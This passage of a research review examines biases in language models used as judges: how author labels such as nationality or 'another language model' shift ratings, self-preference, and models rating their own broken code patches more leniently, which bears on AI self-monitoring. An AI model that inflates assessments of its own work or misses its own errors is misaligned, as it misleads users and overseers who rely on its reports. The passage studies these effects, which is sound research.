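| Mistral Large | −0.85 | −4.51 |
| o3-mini | +0.60 | −2.64 |

The label "a person" also slightly lowered agreement for the first three judges, but raised o3-mini's by 0.67 points. The gap between a human and an AI label was therefore even smaller than it appears in the table. A difference of less than one point in 100 is weak evidence of "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is how Spitale interprets it in the press release.

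### The label "a person from China"

Across all 24 topics, the Chinese label lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points, the largest drop among the four models. The preprint reports that the other three models also agreed significantly less, but it shows the size of their overall drops only in a chart.

DeepSeek's drop varied widely across topics. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the published averages are enough to calculate the Taiwan figure and the average for the topics outside international relations.

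| Topic | Change in DeepSeek's agreement |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's sovereignty | about −51 points |
| War in Ukraine | −23.19 points |
| War in Gaza | +1.17 points |
| Average of the other 21 topics | about −3.6 points |

Statements about Taiwan and Ukraine account for half of DeepSeek's overall drop in agreement. The label also had large effects on some other topics. It clearly lowered DeepSeek's agreement with statements about media freedom, but not with statements about health misinformation or the regulation of social media. It had no visible effect on the three environmental topics.

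On international relations, Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller drop was. The test compares the ranks of the scores rather than their averages, so a few very large drops could lower Mistral's average without changing most of the ranks. The test also treats the two sets of ratings as unrelated, even though they cover the same statements, so a paired test would have made better use of the design.

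Each judge rated each statement only once per condition, so random variation could have affected any single example.

### One statement about Taiwan

Germani and Spitale illustrate the effect with a statement written by Grok 2 that calls for recognizing Taiwan as a sovereign state, citing democracy and self-determination. DeepSeek gave the statement 85% when told the author was "a person". It based its explanation on the argument's coherence, with the reservation that the statement "overlooks One-China policy complexities".

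When the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek gave the same statement 0%. It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, and so should not be arguing for independence. (The press release describes falls of "up to 75 percent" on topics like Taiwan, without specifying whether this refers to single statements or averages.)

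DeepSeek's agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% when the statement was attributed to a person from China, because the statement conflicted with China's state-controlled media system. Under the same label, its agreement with a statement it had written itself condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine fell from 95% to 15%, because China is officially neutral.

These explanations suggest that the label changed how DeepSeek interpreted the instruction "Rate your agreement", which does not specify whose point of view to use. DeepSeek seems to have judged whether the position was reasonable when no country was given, but whether a Chinese author should hold it when the label was Chinese. A score of zero makes more sense under the second interpretation.

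Germani and Spitale similarly argue that the models expect people to share their government's position and judge the text against that expected position. If so, DeepSeek's scores of 85% and 0% measure different things, and the drop between them doesn't show how much less convincing DeepSeek found the argument.

The expectation is crude, since "a person from China" is not a government spokesperson. Models make similar assumptions in *silicon sampling*, where they stand in for survey respondents. The title of *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) indicates that a country's name leads models to answer from a general assumption about that country.

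DeepSeek also openly acknowledged the label's influence, whereas the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' studies almost never mentioned human or AI labels. Germani and Spitale collected an explanation with every rating but discuss only a handful of examples, so their study doesn't show how often the judges acknowledged this influence.

### Whether this is "anti-Chinese bias"

Germani and Spitale call the effect an "anti-Chinese bias", but argue that it comes from a shortcut rather than xenophobia. The term is accurate in that all four judges agreed less, on average, with statements attributed to a Chinese author. But it could also suggest that the judges mark down anything attributed to a Chinese author, and several results are evidence against that.

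Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare an agreement score of 95% when the stated author was "a person", and 0% when it was "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the proposal didn't match the American healthcare system. Many Americans support such a policy, so this is the same mistake as in the Taiwan example. Grok 2 and, to a lesser extent, DeepSeek and o3-mini also gave lower agreement scores to healthcare statements in general when the stated author was American.

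The Gaza results show the same pattern, but more weakly. DeepSeek agreed 1.17 points more with statements attributed to a Chinese author than in the blind condition, and 1.47 points less when the author was American. Mistral's figures were +0.9 and −1.78. This may be because the statements were closer to China's official position than to the US position, but the preprint doesn't examine this. All these effects are tiny compared with the 51-point drop on Taiwan, so they show that the Chinese label doesn't always lower agreement, but they aren't evidence of an equally strong bias in the other direction.

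The choice of statements makes it hard to tell a general prejudice against Chinese authors from a preference for positions that fit the author. The models wrote the positions they judged to be right, so the study did not deliberately include opposing positions on each topic. A better test would pair a statement for Taiwanese independence with one for unification, and give each a Chinese and an American label. A general prejudice would lower the scores of both statements under the Chinese label. If scores instead depend on how well the position fits the author, the Chinese label should lower the score of the independence statement and raise the score of the unification statement.

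In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues for the second explanation and summarises a similar preregistered experiment using political organisations instead of countries. The judges rated the strength of opposing arguments about AI policy in the US, government borrowing in Germany and nuclear power in Switzerland. The table gives one judge's average ratings, those of GPT-6 Sol, for two arguments about US policy. CODEPINK is an anti-war organisation.

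| Argument | CODEPINK label | College Republicans label |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Attributing the arguments to CODEPINK lowered GPT-6 Sol's score for the national-security argument by 0.28 points but did not change its score for the civil-rights argument. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both scores by about the same amount. GPT-6 Sol was rating the arguments' strength rather than its agreement with them, so a poor fit between author and position can affect judgments of quality too.

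A model can also give one label higher ratings overall while responding to whether the argument fits the author. Averaged over the two arguments, text attributed to the College Republicans scored 0.13 points higher, and scores rose or fell by about 0.15 depending on fit. Loi doesn't claim that fit explains everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still rated two German groups differently when they were on the same side of the debate over borrowing, and GPT-4o's ratings showed little sign of depending on fit. The experiment had no blind condition, so it can't show whether a difference comes from a penalty for one label or a bonus for another.

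An argument can receive a higher rating when it conflicts with its supposed author's known views. In an earlier, exploratory test, Loi gave Claude Sonnet 4 an argument for relaxing Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The argument's rating rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when Loi attributed it to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. The model's stated reason was that the economic case must be strong if it had changed Lindner's mind. In another conversation, the same model lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 because the supposed author's party usually favours public investment. Each test presented several labels in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

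Both reactions could be reasonable, because people who argue against their own side may have good reasons, or the attribution may be false. Loi therefore recommends that judges separately assess the quality of the argument, the credibility of the source, and whether the source is likely to have written the text. DeepSeek seems to have counted doubt about authorship as disagreement with the text when it gave the Taiwan statement a zero.

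### Distrust of governments

A country's name can have effects that poor fit does not explain. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). One would create a shared online system for customs paperwork, and the other a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. The prompt ended by naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the policy. The named supporter was an endorser rather than an author, but the policy text stayed the same.

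Chupilkin ran the test twice, once asking only for a score and once also asking for a short justification. The table gives the average scores with American and Chinese support.

| Judge | US, score only | China, score only | US, with justification | China, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
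| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

China's support for simpler customs paperwork is unsurprising, so a mismatch between the country and the policy can't easily explain these gaps. The justifications mention surveillance, access to data and ulterior motives. Chinese support lowered Claude's score by 8 points for the customs policy and by about 27 for the cybersecurity policy, where such concerns are more relevant. Russian support also lowered the scores given by GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

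Distrust of this kind may be partly justified, because a policy's backers can affect how it works in practice. It is harder to justify toward a private individual from the same country. Chupilkin's results don't show that the models extend their distrust of the Chinese government to Chinese people, but they make it plausible that general distrust, rather than poor fit, caused some of the smaller drops in Germani and Spitale's study. Chupilkin tested only two policies and ran each prompt ten times, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

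Asking for an explanation can also change the scores. DeepSeek treated American and Chinese support almost identically when it gave only a score, but a gap of 13 points appeared when it also had to justify the score. For Gemini, the same request cut the gap from 35 points to 16. Germani and Spitale asked for an explanation in every condition, so their study can't show how much the Chinese label would have lowered agreement if the models had given only a number. This limitation matters particularly for DeepSeek, which had the largest drops, although Chupilkin tested a different DeepSeek model.

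### When the label named the judge itself

Three of the four judges, DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Mistral, agreed less with statements labeled with their own names than in the blind condition, whether they or another model had written the statement. The fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. In some other studies, self-labels raise scores.

This isn't necessarily a bias against their own work, because the same three judges gave their highest ratings in the blind condition, so almost any label might have lowered their agreement. Mistral also agreed most, on average, when it saw no name, but it favoured its own name over other models' names on the origin of COVID-19. It gave those statements 98.3% agreement under its own name and between 94.5% and 94.8% under the other three.

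The label that named DeepSeek as the author also gave its nationality, describing it as "a LLM from China". DeepSeek's agreement with statements under this label was especially low on international relations and on information policy, which includes media freedom. The label "a person from China" also had a strong effect in these areas. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement for Taiwanese independence at 50% with no source label, but rated a similar statement at 0% under its own name, citing the One-China policy. Because the two statements were not identical, this comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. However, in its reasoning before the second score, DeepSeek weighed the quality of the argument against the official Chinese position, which suggests that it reacted to the country in the label as well as to its own name.

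The self-labels also depended on the judge model recognising its own name, because the prompt gave the author as, for example, "Mistral, a LLM from France", without adding "you wrote this". A judge that failed to recognise its name would have treated the label as referring to another model.

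## Telling a judge that the work is its own

Telling a judge that a text is its own could raise the score because the judge favours its own work. But a judge may favour its own work even without a label, because it recognises the text or scores its own style higher. Research on self-preference began with this unlabelled case.

### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, with no names attached. In separate prompts, it answered which summary was better and which it had written. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

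| Model | Recognition: XSUM | Recognition: CNN | Preference: XSUM | Preference: CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own XSUM summaries. Its recognition score rose to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose to 0.898. They treat this as initial evidence, but not proof, that models prefer their own work because they recognise it.

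Their control models suggest that recognition and preference could rise and fall together even if neither caused the other. When they trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, it scored 0.169 for recognition and 0.188 for preference on that collection. A version trained to pick the summary with more vowels scored 0.176 and 0.171. Each version's two scores were close, so the training may have taught the model one rule that it then applied to any choice between two summaries.

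A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour familiar text, with familiarity measured by perplexity. The better a model predicts a text, the lower the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models tend to give their own writing low perplexity because they produced it by picking tokens to which they assigned high probability.

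Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public collection of paired chatbot answers with votes from human users. They could calculate perplexity for six of their eight judges. Four of those six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the human voters did. Four also responded to perplexity similarly whether or not they had written one of the answers.

GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study, but its perplexity figures were unavailable, so the explanation remains untested on it. GPT-4 agreed with human voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first to get a bias score of 0.52. However, voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of all these pairs, and the few it lost may have been the closest calls, which any judge would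 find harder.

### Better answers and harder questions

A judge's preference for its own answer is not a bias if that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answers were correct. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models.

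Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. In pairs of answers to maths problems where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible because Qwen was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and chooses it every time. In the other five pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer four times. It has then chosen its own answer 99 times and been right in 95 of them, or 96%, but it has also chosen 80% of its own wrong answers.

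The 86% could reflect error rather than favouritism. A model that solved a problem wrongly will often misjudge other people's solutions to it too, just as a pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark 54 as correct on anyone's paper.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate a judge's preference for its own work from the effect of a hard question. They start with a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge gives to its own answer. Then they replace that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the same rival, and record the probability that the judge gives to the replacement. The question is equally hard, but neither answer is now the judge's. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves the judge's extra preference for its own work.

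| Judge and test | Probability given to its own worse answer | Extra preference for its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

GPT-4's negative result is notable because it comes from one of the collections that Panickssery and colleagues used. When its own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 was less likely to choose it than to choose another model's worse summary. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this depends on GPT-5's taste.)

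Roytburg and colleagues conclude that judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. That figure matches the simple average of the percentage reductions for every combination of judge and test except the four involving GPT models. In that average, a judge that ends up favouring others' work counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets the preference remaining in other judges. About half of the combinations still showed a statistically significant preference for the judge's own work, and the larger Qwen models showed it fairly consistently.

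The comparison also depends on the substitute answer being as convincing as the judge's own. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge, and the results were similar. This supports the idea that judges often favor a wrong answer because they mistake it for a correct one, whoever wrote it.

### Where a preference remains

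Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, give evidence that self-preference persists even when the criteria are objective. Their judges checked one requirement at a time, such as "no commas" or whether a program would pass a particular test, and software determined the right answer. They measured how often a judge passed a text on a requirement it had failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own texts by the rate for texts from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

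On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20, GPT-oss-120B's was 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. On written instructions such as the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those differences were statistically significant.

A ratio of 20 can come from low error rates. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has that ratio, and GPT-5 was right in 97% of its programming verdicts overall. GPT-5 may also be especially poor at seeing bugs in its own programs, because it did not prevent them when writing the code. The ratio does not adjust for this, although Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favoured themselves after controls for difficulty and judge quality. They also found a similar preference for other models in the judge's family, which shared habits and blind spots could explain without any recognition of authorship.

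The direction varies more on subjective criteria. In a test of medical conversations, six of the 12 judges were significantly more lenient towards themselves and four were significantly stricter. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.54, and Llama 4 Maverick the lowest, 0.71. The test used a majority vote among five models as the reference, because no software can check whether a reply has the right tone.

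In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found preferences in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general questions on a ten-point scale. The researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 and treated them as equally good. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. A model's self-preference is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs written entirely by other models.

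Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Seven of the 20 models often failed to identify the better answer even when it was much better. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves by a clear margin and four favoured others.

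The baseline, as defined, can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It measures how often the judge picks a designated answer, and every pair counts twice, once with each answer designated. On average it must therefore equal half the share of pairs in which the judge chose consistently, whatever sort of answer the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself if it writes long answers, and to favour others if it writes short ones. The results show which judges are likely to score themselves generously or harshly, but not whether authorship is the reason.

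Asking judges to reason more has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter comparison and found that the benefit was inconsistent, with some Qwen models favouring themselves more when they reasoned. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on written instructions.

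### Names that carry a reputation

Label swaps avoid most of these problems because the text stays the same. In an early example, Panickssery and colleagues repeated the choice between two summaries, adding a note after each summary to name its source. They first named the sources correctly, then swapped the names. The table shows the average probability the judge gave to the summary it had actually written.

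| Judge and collection | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, CNN | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, CNN | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4 switched to the other summary when that summary was labeled as GPT-4's. On CNN, it mostly stayed with its own text, which it had strongly preferred without labels. In Haverals and Martin's literary comparisons, labels also mattered most when the choice was close. Llama 2's scores jumped when labels were added but did not change when the names were swapped, so the names themselves can't have caused the jump.

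*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to three well-known brands. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote short blog posts for the same ten titles. All three then picked the best post for each title with no labels, with true labels, and with two sets of labels that gave every post a false name.

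Without labels, Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time, when an even split would be 33%. It chose them 60% of the time under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's name and 18% under Gemini's. Gemini also chose its own posts less often under the Gemini name, 11% of the time compared with 45% without labels and 51% under Claude's name. Scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved in the same directions, but by no more than 12 percentage points.

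The paper states that judges favoured whatever they believed to be their own work. Its figures for Gemini contradict this and suggest that the "Claude" label had a good reputation and the "Gemini" label a bad one. Reputation could also explain most of Claude's apparent self-preference, because adding true labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts by 13 points and ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts by 11.

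If Claude scores a text differently when it is labeled "written by Claude", the change could therefore come from being told that the text is its own or from being told that it came from a model people rate highly. The same ambiguity affects Germani and Spitale's political study, where self-labels lowered agreement for three of the four judges.

The sizes of Saraf and colleagues' effects are uncertain because the votes cover only ten titles and the paper reports no significance tests. All three labels also changed at once, so a post could lose votes because of its own new label or because a rival had gained a better one. The effect of a model's reputation may also not persist in newer judges. When Lukassen and colleagues attached the names of strong models to worse answers, none of their five 2026 judges met the criterion for bias.

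### Judging choices instead of writing

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed brand names from the labels and writing style from the texts. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, covering events, characters, settings and style. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The judges rated the resulting 300 sets without seeing any stories. Because the models had not written the constraints, the sets did not contain their vocabulary or phrasing.

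The choices still differed by model. A simple classifier guessed which model had chosen each set by looking at the five most similar sets. It was right 50.7% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. GPT-5.5's choices were the most repetitive, and Mistral Large 3's were close to random. Self-preference was therefore possible in principle, because each model's choices were partly identifiable.

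The same ten models rated every set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, whether the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Each model rated each set three times with no source label. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.3 and a smaller Qwen model rated their own sets 0.67 and 0.90 points lower.

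These raw gaps mix self-preference with quality. Kimi's sets also scored well with nearly every other judge, so Kimi may simply have chosen well. Chae and colleagues used a regression to separate the two. It treats each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall average + judge's leniency + chooser's quality + quality of this set + bonus if the judge chose it

The regression estimates the first four parts from the whole table of scores. If Kimi is a strict judge and a good chooser, for example, the regression uses both facts to predict the scores Kimi would give its own sets without favouritism. The bonus is the average amount by which judges' scores for their own sets exceed these predictions.

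Across all ten judges, the bonus was a statistically significant 0.18 points. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. On each criterion, at least 81% of their ratings were one of two adjacent marks. Without them, the bonus fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. On originality alone, the other eight judges marked their own sets down by 0.13 points.

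Judges with no strong opinions could create an apparent bonus for their own sets. If a judge gives every set a 6, and all the other judges mark that judge's own sets one point below average, the regression predicts that it will give those sets roughly a 5. The extra point then looks like favouritism, even though the judge gave every set the same score.

Excluding judges after seeing their scores can affect the result, so Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, letting each judge have its own bonus or penalty and estimating the average. It was again 0.18 points, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44 because the judges differed so much. The average is compatible with both zero and a sizeable preference. The data give no good evidence of a self-preference shared by all judges, but they don't show that each judge is neutral.

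### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues assembled 40 pairs of sets per judge, each with one set by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind ratings of the two sets had to average within 0.25 points of each other and differ by no more than one point on any criterion.

The judge then rated every set separately under two labels. One told it that the set was "your own selection", and the other attributed it to "another language model". Each label was true for half the sets and false for the rest, and neither named a company or model. The average scores were:

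| Actual source | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own set | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

In a second regression on the data in this table, the self-label raised the score by 0.43 points (*p* < 0.001). The effect of the actual source was 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero. The interaction between label and source was −0.01, also indistinguishable from zero, so a false self-label raised the score about as much as a true one.

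The researchers had matched the sets on the judge's own blind scores, so those scores already included any bonus the judge gave its own work. The tiny effect of the actual source therefore mainly confirms that the matching succeeded, and is not further evidence against self-preference.

The label changed the scores on all four criteria. The effect was largest for whether the elements depended on one another (0.57 points) and for originality (0.53), and smaller for whether the story was worth telling (0.32) and for coherence (0.29).

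Comparing each judge's labelled scores with its earlier blind scores shows which label affected its scoring. The table gives the change from the blind score.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
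| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.28 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other-label. Six raised their scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other-label. Claude and DeepSeek significantly changed their scores only under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only under the other-label. Llama lowered its scores under both labels.

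On average, about two thirds of the 0.43 points came from marking down "another language model". Under that label, the judge is told both that the work is somebody else's and that a machine produced it, while "your own selection" doesn't mention machines. Several earlier experiments found that judges mark down text labelled as AI work, so part of the apparent penalty for others could be a penalty for AI. A third label, such as "a human writer's selection", would help separate the two penalties. If judges marked that down too, the penalty would be for other authors in general.

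Besides authorship, the self-label includes the claim that the judge earlier picked these constraints as the most useful ones for a story. A high mark could then be an attempt to stay consistent with that choice, which was already a judgment of their quality. This would still distort the score when the label is false, but it isn't quite the same as favouring one's own writing.

### Research proposals

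Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test on full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals on three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The researchers again matched pairs by blind score, this time within half a point on the overall mark, and used the same kind of anonymous labels. The judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

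| Criterion | Change under the self-label, compared with the other-label | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 | < 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.24 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 | 0.20 |
| Feasibility | −0.12 | 0.016 |

As before, the actual source made no significant difference. The label effect was much weaker, though, at 0.20 points, or about 2% of the scale's range. For story constraints, it was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the range. One possible reason is that a proposal gives the judge more to assess than a list of sentences does. Another is that picking constraints means having already judged them the best option, which isn't true of writing a proposal.

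Feasibility scores, by contrast, fell when judges were told the proposal was their own. Chae and colleagues take this as a sign that a self-label doesn't simply make judges more generous. It may instead change their overall impression of the proposal, so that if it seems bolder and more original, it also seems harder to carry out. However, the feasibility result is the least secure of the four significant ones. A standard correction for testing five criteria would require a *p*-value below 0.01, which the other three results meet but feasibility does not.

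### Being told and recognising

Panickssery and colleagues hypothesise that a judge first recognises its own text and then scores it higher because of that. The self-label experiment skips the first step by telling the judge who the author is. Judges gave higher scores to work they were told was theirs, even when it wasn't, which supports the second step.

Chae and colleagues suggest that self-preference vanished in the blind test because each model's taste left traces too faint for the judge to notice. They didn't report asking the judges to identify the sets they had chosen, so the suggestion is untested. A classifier that compares 300 sets at once has far more evidence than a judge reading one.

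Recognition is also harder when a judge sees only one text. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models single summaries and asked "did you write this?", only GPT-4 had any real success, and even it nearly always leaned towards "no", including for its own summaries. If newer models behave similarly, recognition would matter more in paired choice than in single-text scoring. Pombal and colleagues did find much stronger self-preference in paired choice than in the other formats.

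The results are weaker evidence against familiarity as an explanation than Chae and colleagues claim. They argue that if judges liked low-perplexity text, each should have preferred its own sets as the most familiar. But the sets all came from the same 200 sentences in shuffled order, so a judge may have found its own sets hardly more predictable than the others, and the study didn't measure perplexity. Familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of an unchanged set, but Wataoka and colleagues offered it to explain preferences without labels, and both effects could exist.

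A direct test would be to ask each judge, in a separate conversation, whether it wrote each text, and then compare its blind scores for texts of equal quality that it claimed and those it denied writing. If recognition drives self-preference, the judge should give higher scores to the texts it claims, including those it claims by mistake. If familiarity drives it, perplexity should predict the scores better than the judge's guesses about authorship do.

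## Judging an answer from earlier in the same conversation

Users often ask a chatbot to judge its own work without saying whose work it is. For example, a programmer asks for a patch (a small change that fixes a problem in a program), then types "Is this correct?" The patch appears in the conversation as the assistant's earlier reply, which implicitly attributes it to the chatbot. Pasting the same patch into a new conversation removes that attribution, because the patch is then part of the user's message.

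A model can tell the difference because chat software marks each message with a role, usually user, assistant or system (the developer's instructions). Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put the same text in each role and compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the activity for the assistant version was distinct from the activity for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also say who wrote the text. Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant role and at most 0.07 in the other roles, even though the model didn't need to have written the text. When the researchers replaced the part of the activity that carried this distinction, the models they edited stopped saying they had written the text. The other 12 models showed neither the distinct activity nor the ability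 to say who wrote the text, so implicit attribution may not affect every judge.

### Rating patches to real software

Li and colleagues didn't ask for ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did, using problems from SWE-Bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that broken patches would be common. Models wrote patches and rated their correctness out of ten in three formats:

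- **Fresh conversation:** the user's message presents "a proposed code patch" and asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch is the assistant's earlier message, and the user asks for a rating of "the above patch".

The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

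| Who wrote the patches | Fresh conversation | Same turn | Previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Another model | not given | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top row is the cleaner comparison because only the format changes. The judge ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in a fresh conversation, 11% in the same-turn format, and 8% in the previous-turn format.

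The two rows are harder to compare because the paper describes them inconsistently. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but a figure caption has GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so either the patches or the judge differs between the rows. The paper also says it presents no same-turn results for other models' patches, yet it reports the 0.99. In the broader comparison across ten models, ratings rose most when the judge had written the patch itself, which supports the general pattern.

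The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. Adding one point to every rating would have left it unchanged, since it depends only on the order of the ratings. Broken patches may have gained more partly because a working patch already rated 9 has little room to rise. A programmer who accepts any patch rated above a fixed threshold would still accept more broken ones.

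The effect also appeared in risk ratings, which Khullar and colleagues used for two further tests. In the first, they kept the patch in the user's message and changed only its stated author, naming the judge itself, another model or nobody. A judge's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Moving the patch to the assistant's turn changed them much more. In the second test, giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating did not consistently reduce the effect.

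A reader commenting on the forum post *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves* noticed that almost every other model seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Unless GPT-5-nano really wrote better patches, most judges were probably less accurate than the 0.99 suggests.

### Errors that models correct only in a user's message

Well before this study, developers were using self-refinement, in which a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, often several times. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that self-refinement made six models' text more fluent but also increased their bias towards their own output. Accurate feedback from outside reduced the bias.

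Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested more directly whether position matters by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but stopped writing without correcting it when the claim was in its own reply.

Tsui measures the gap as a "blind spot":

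blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

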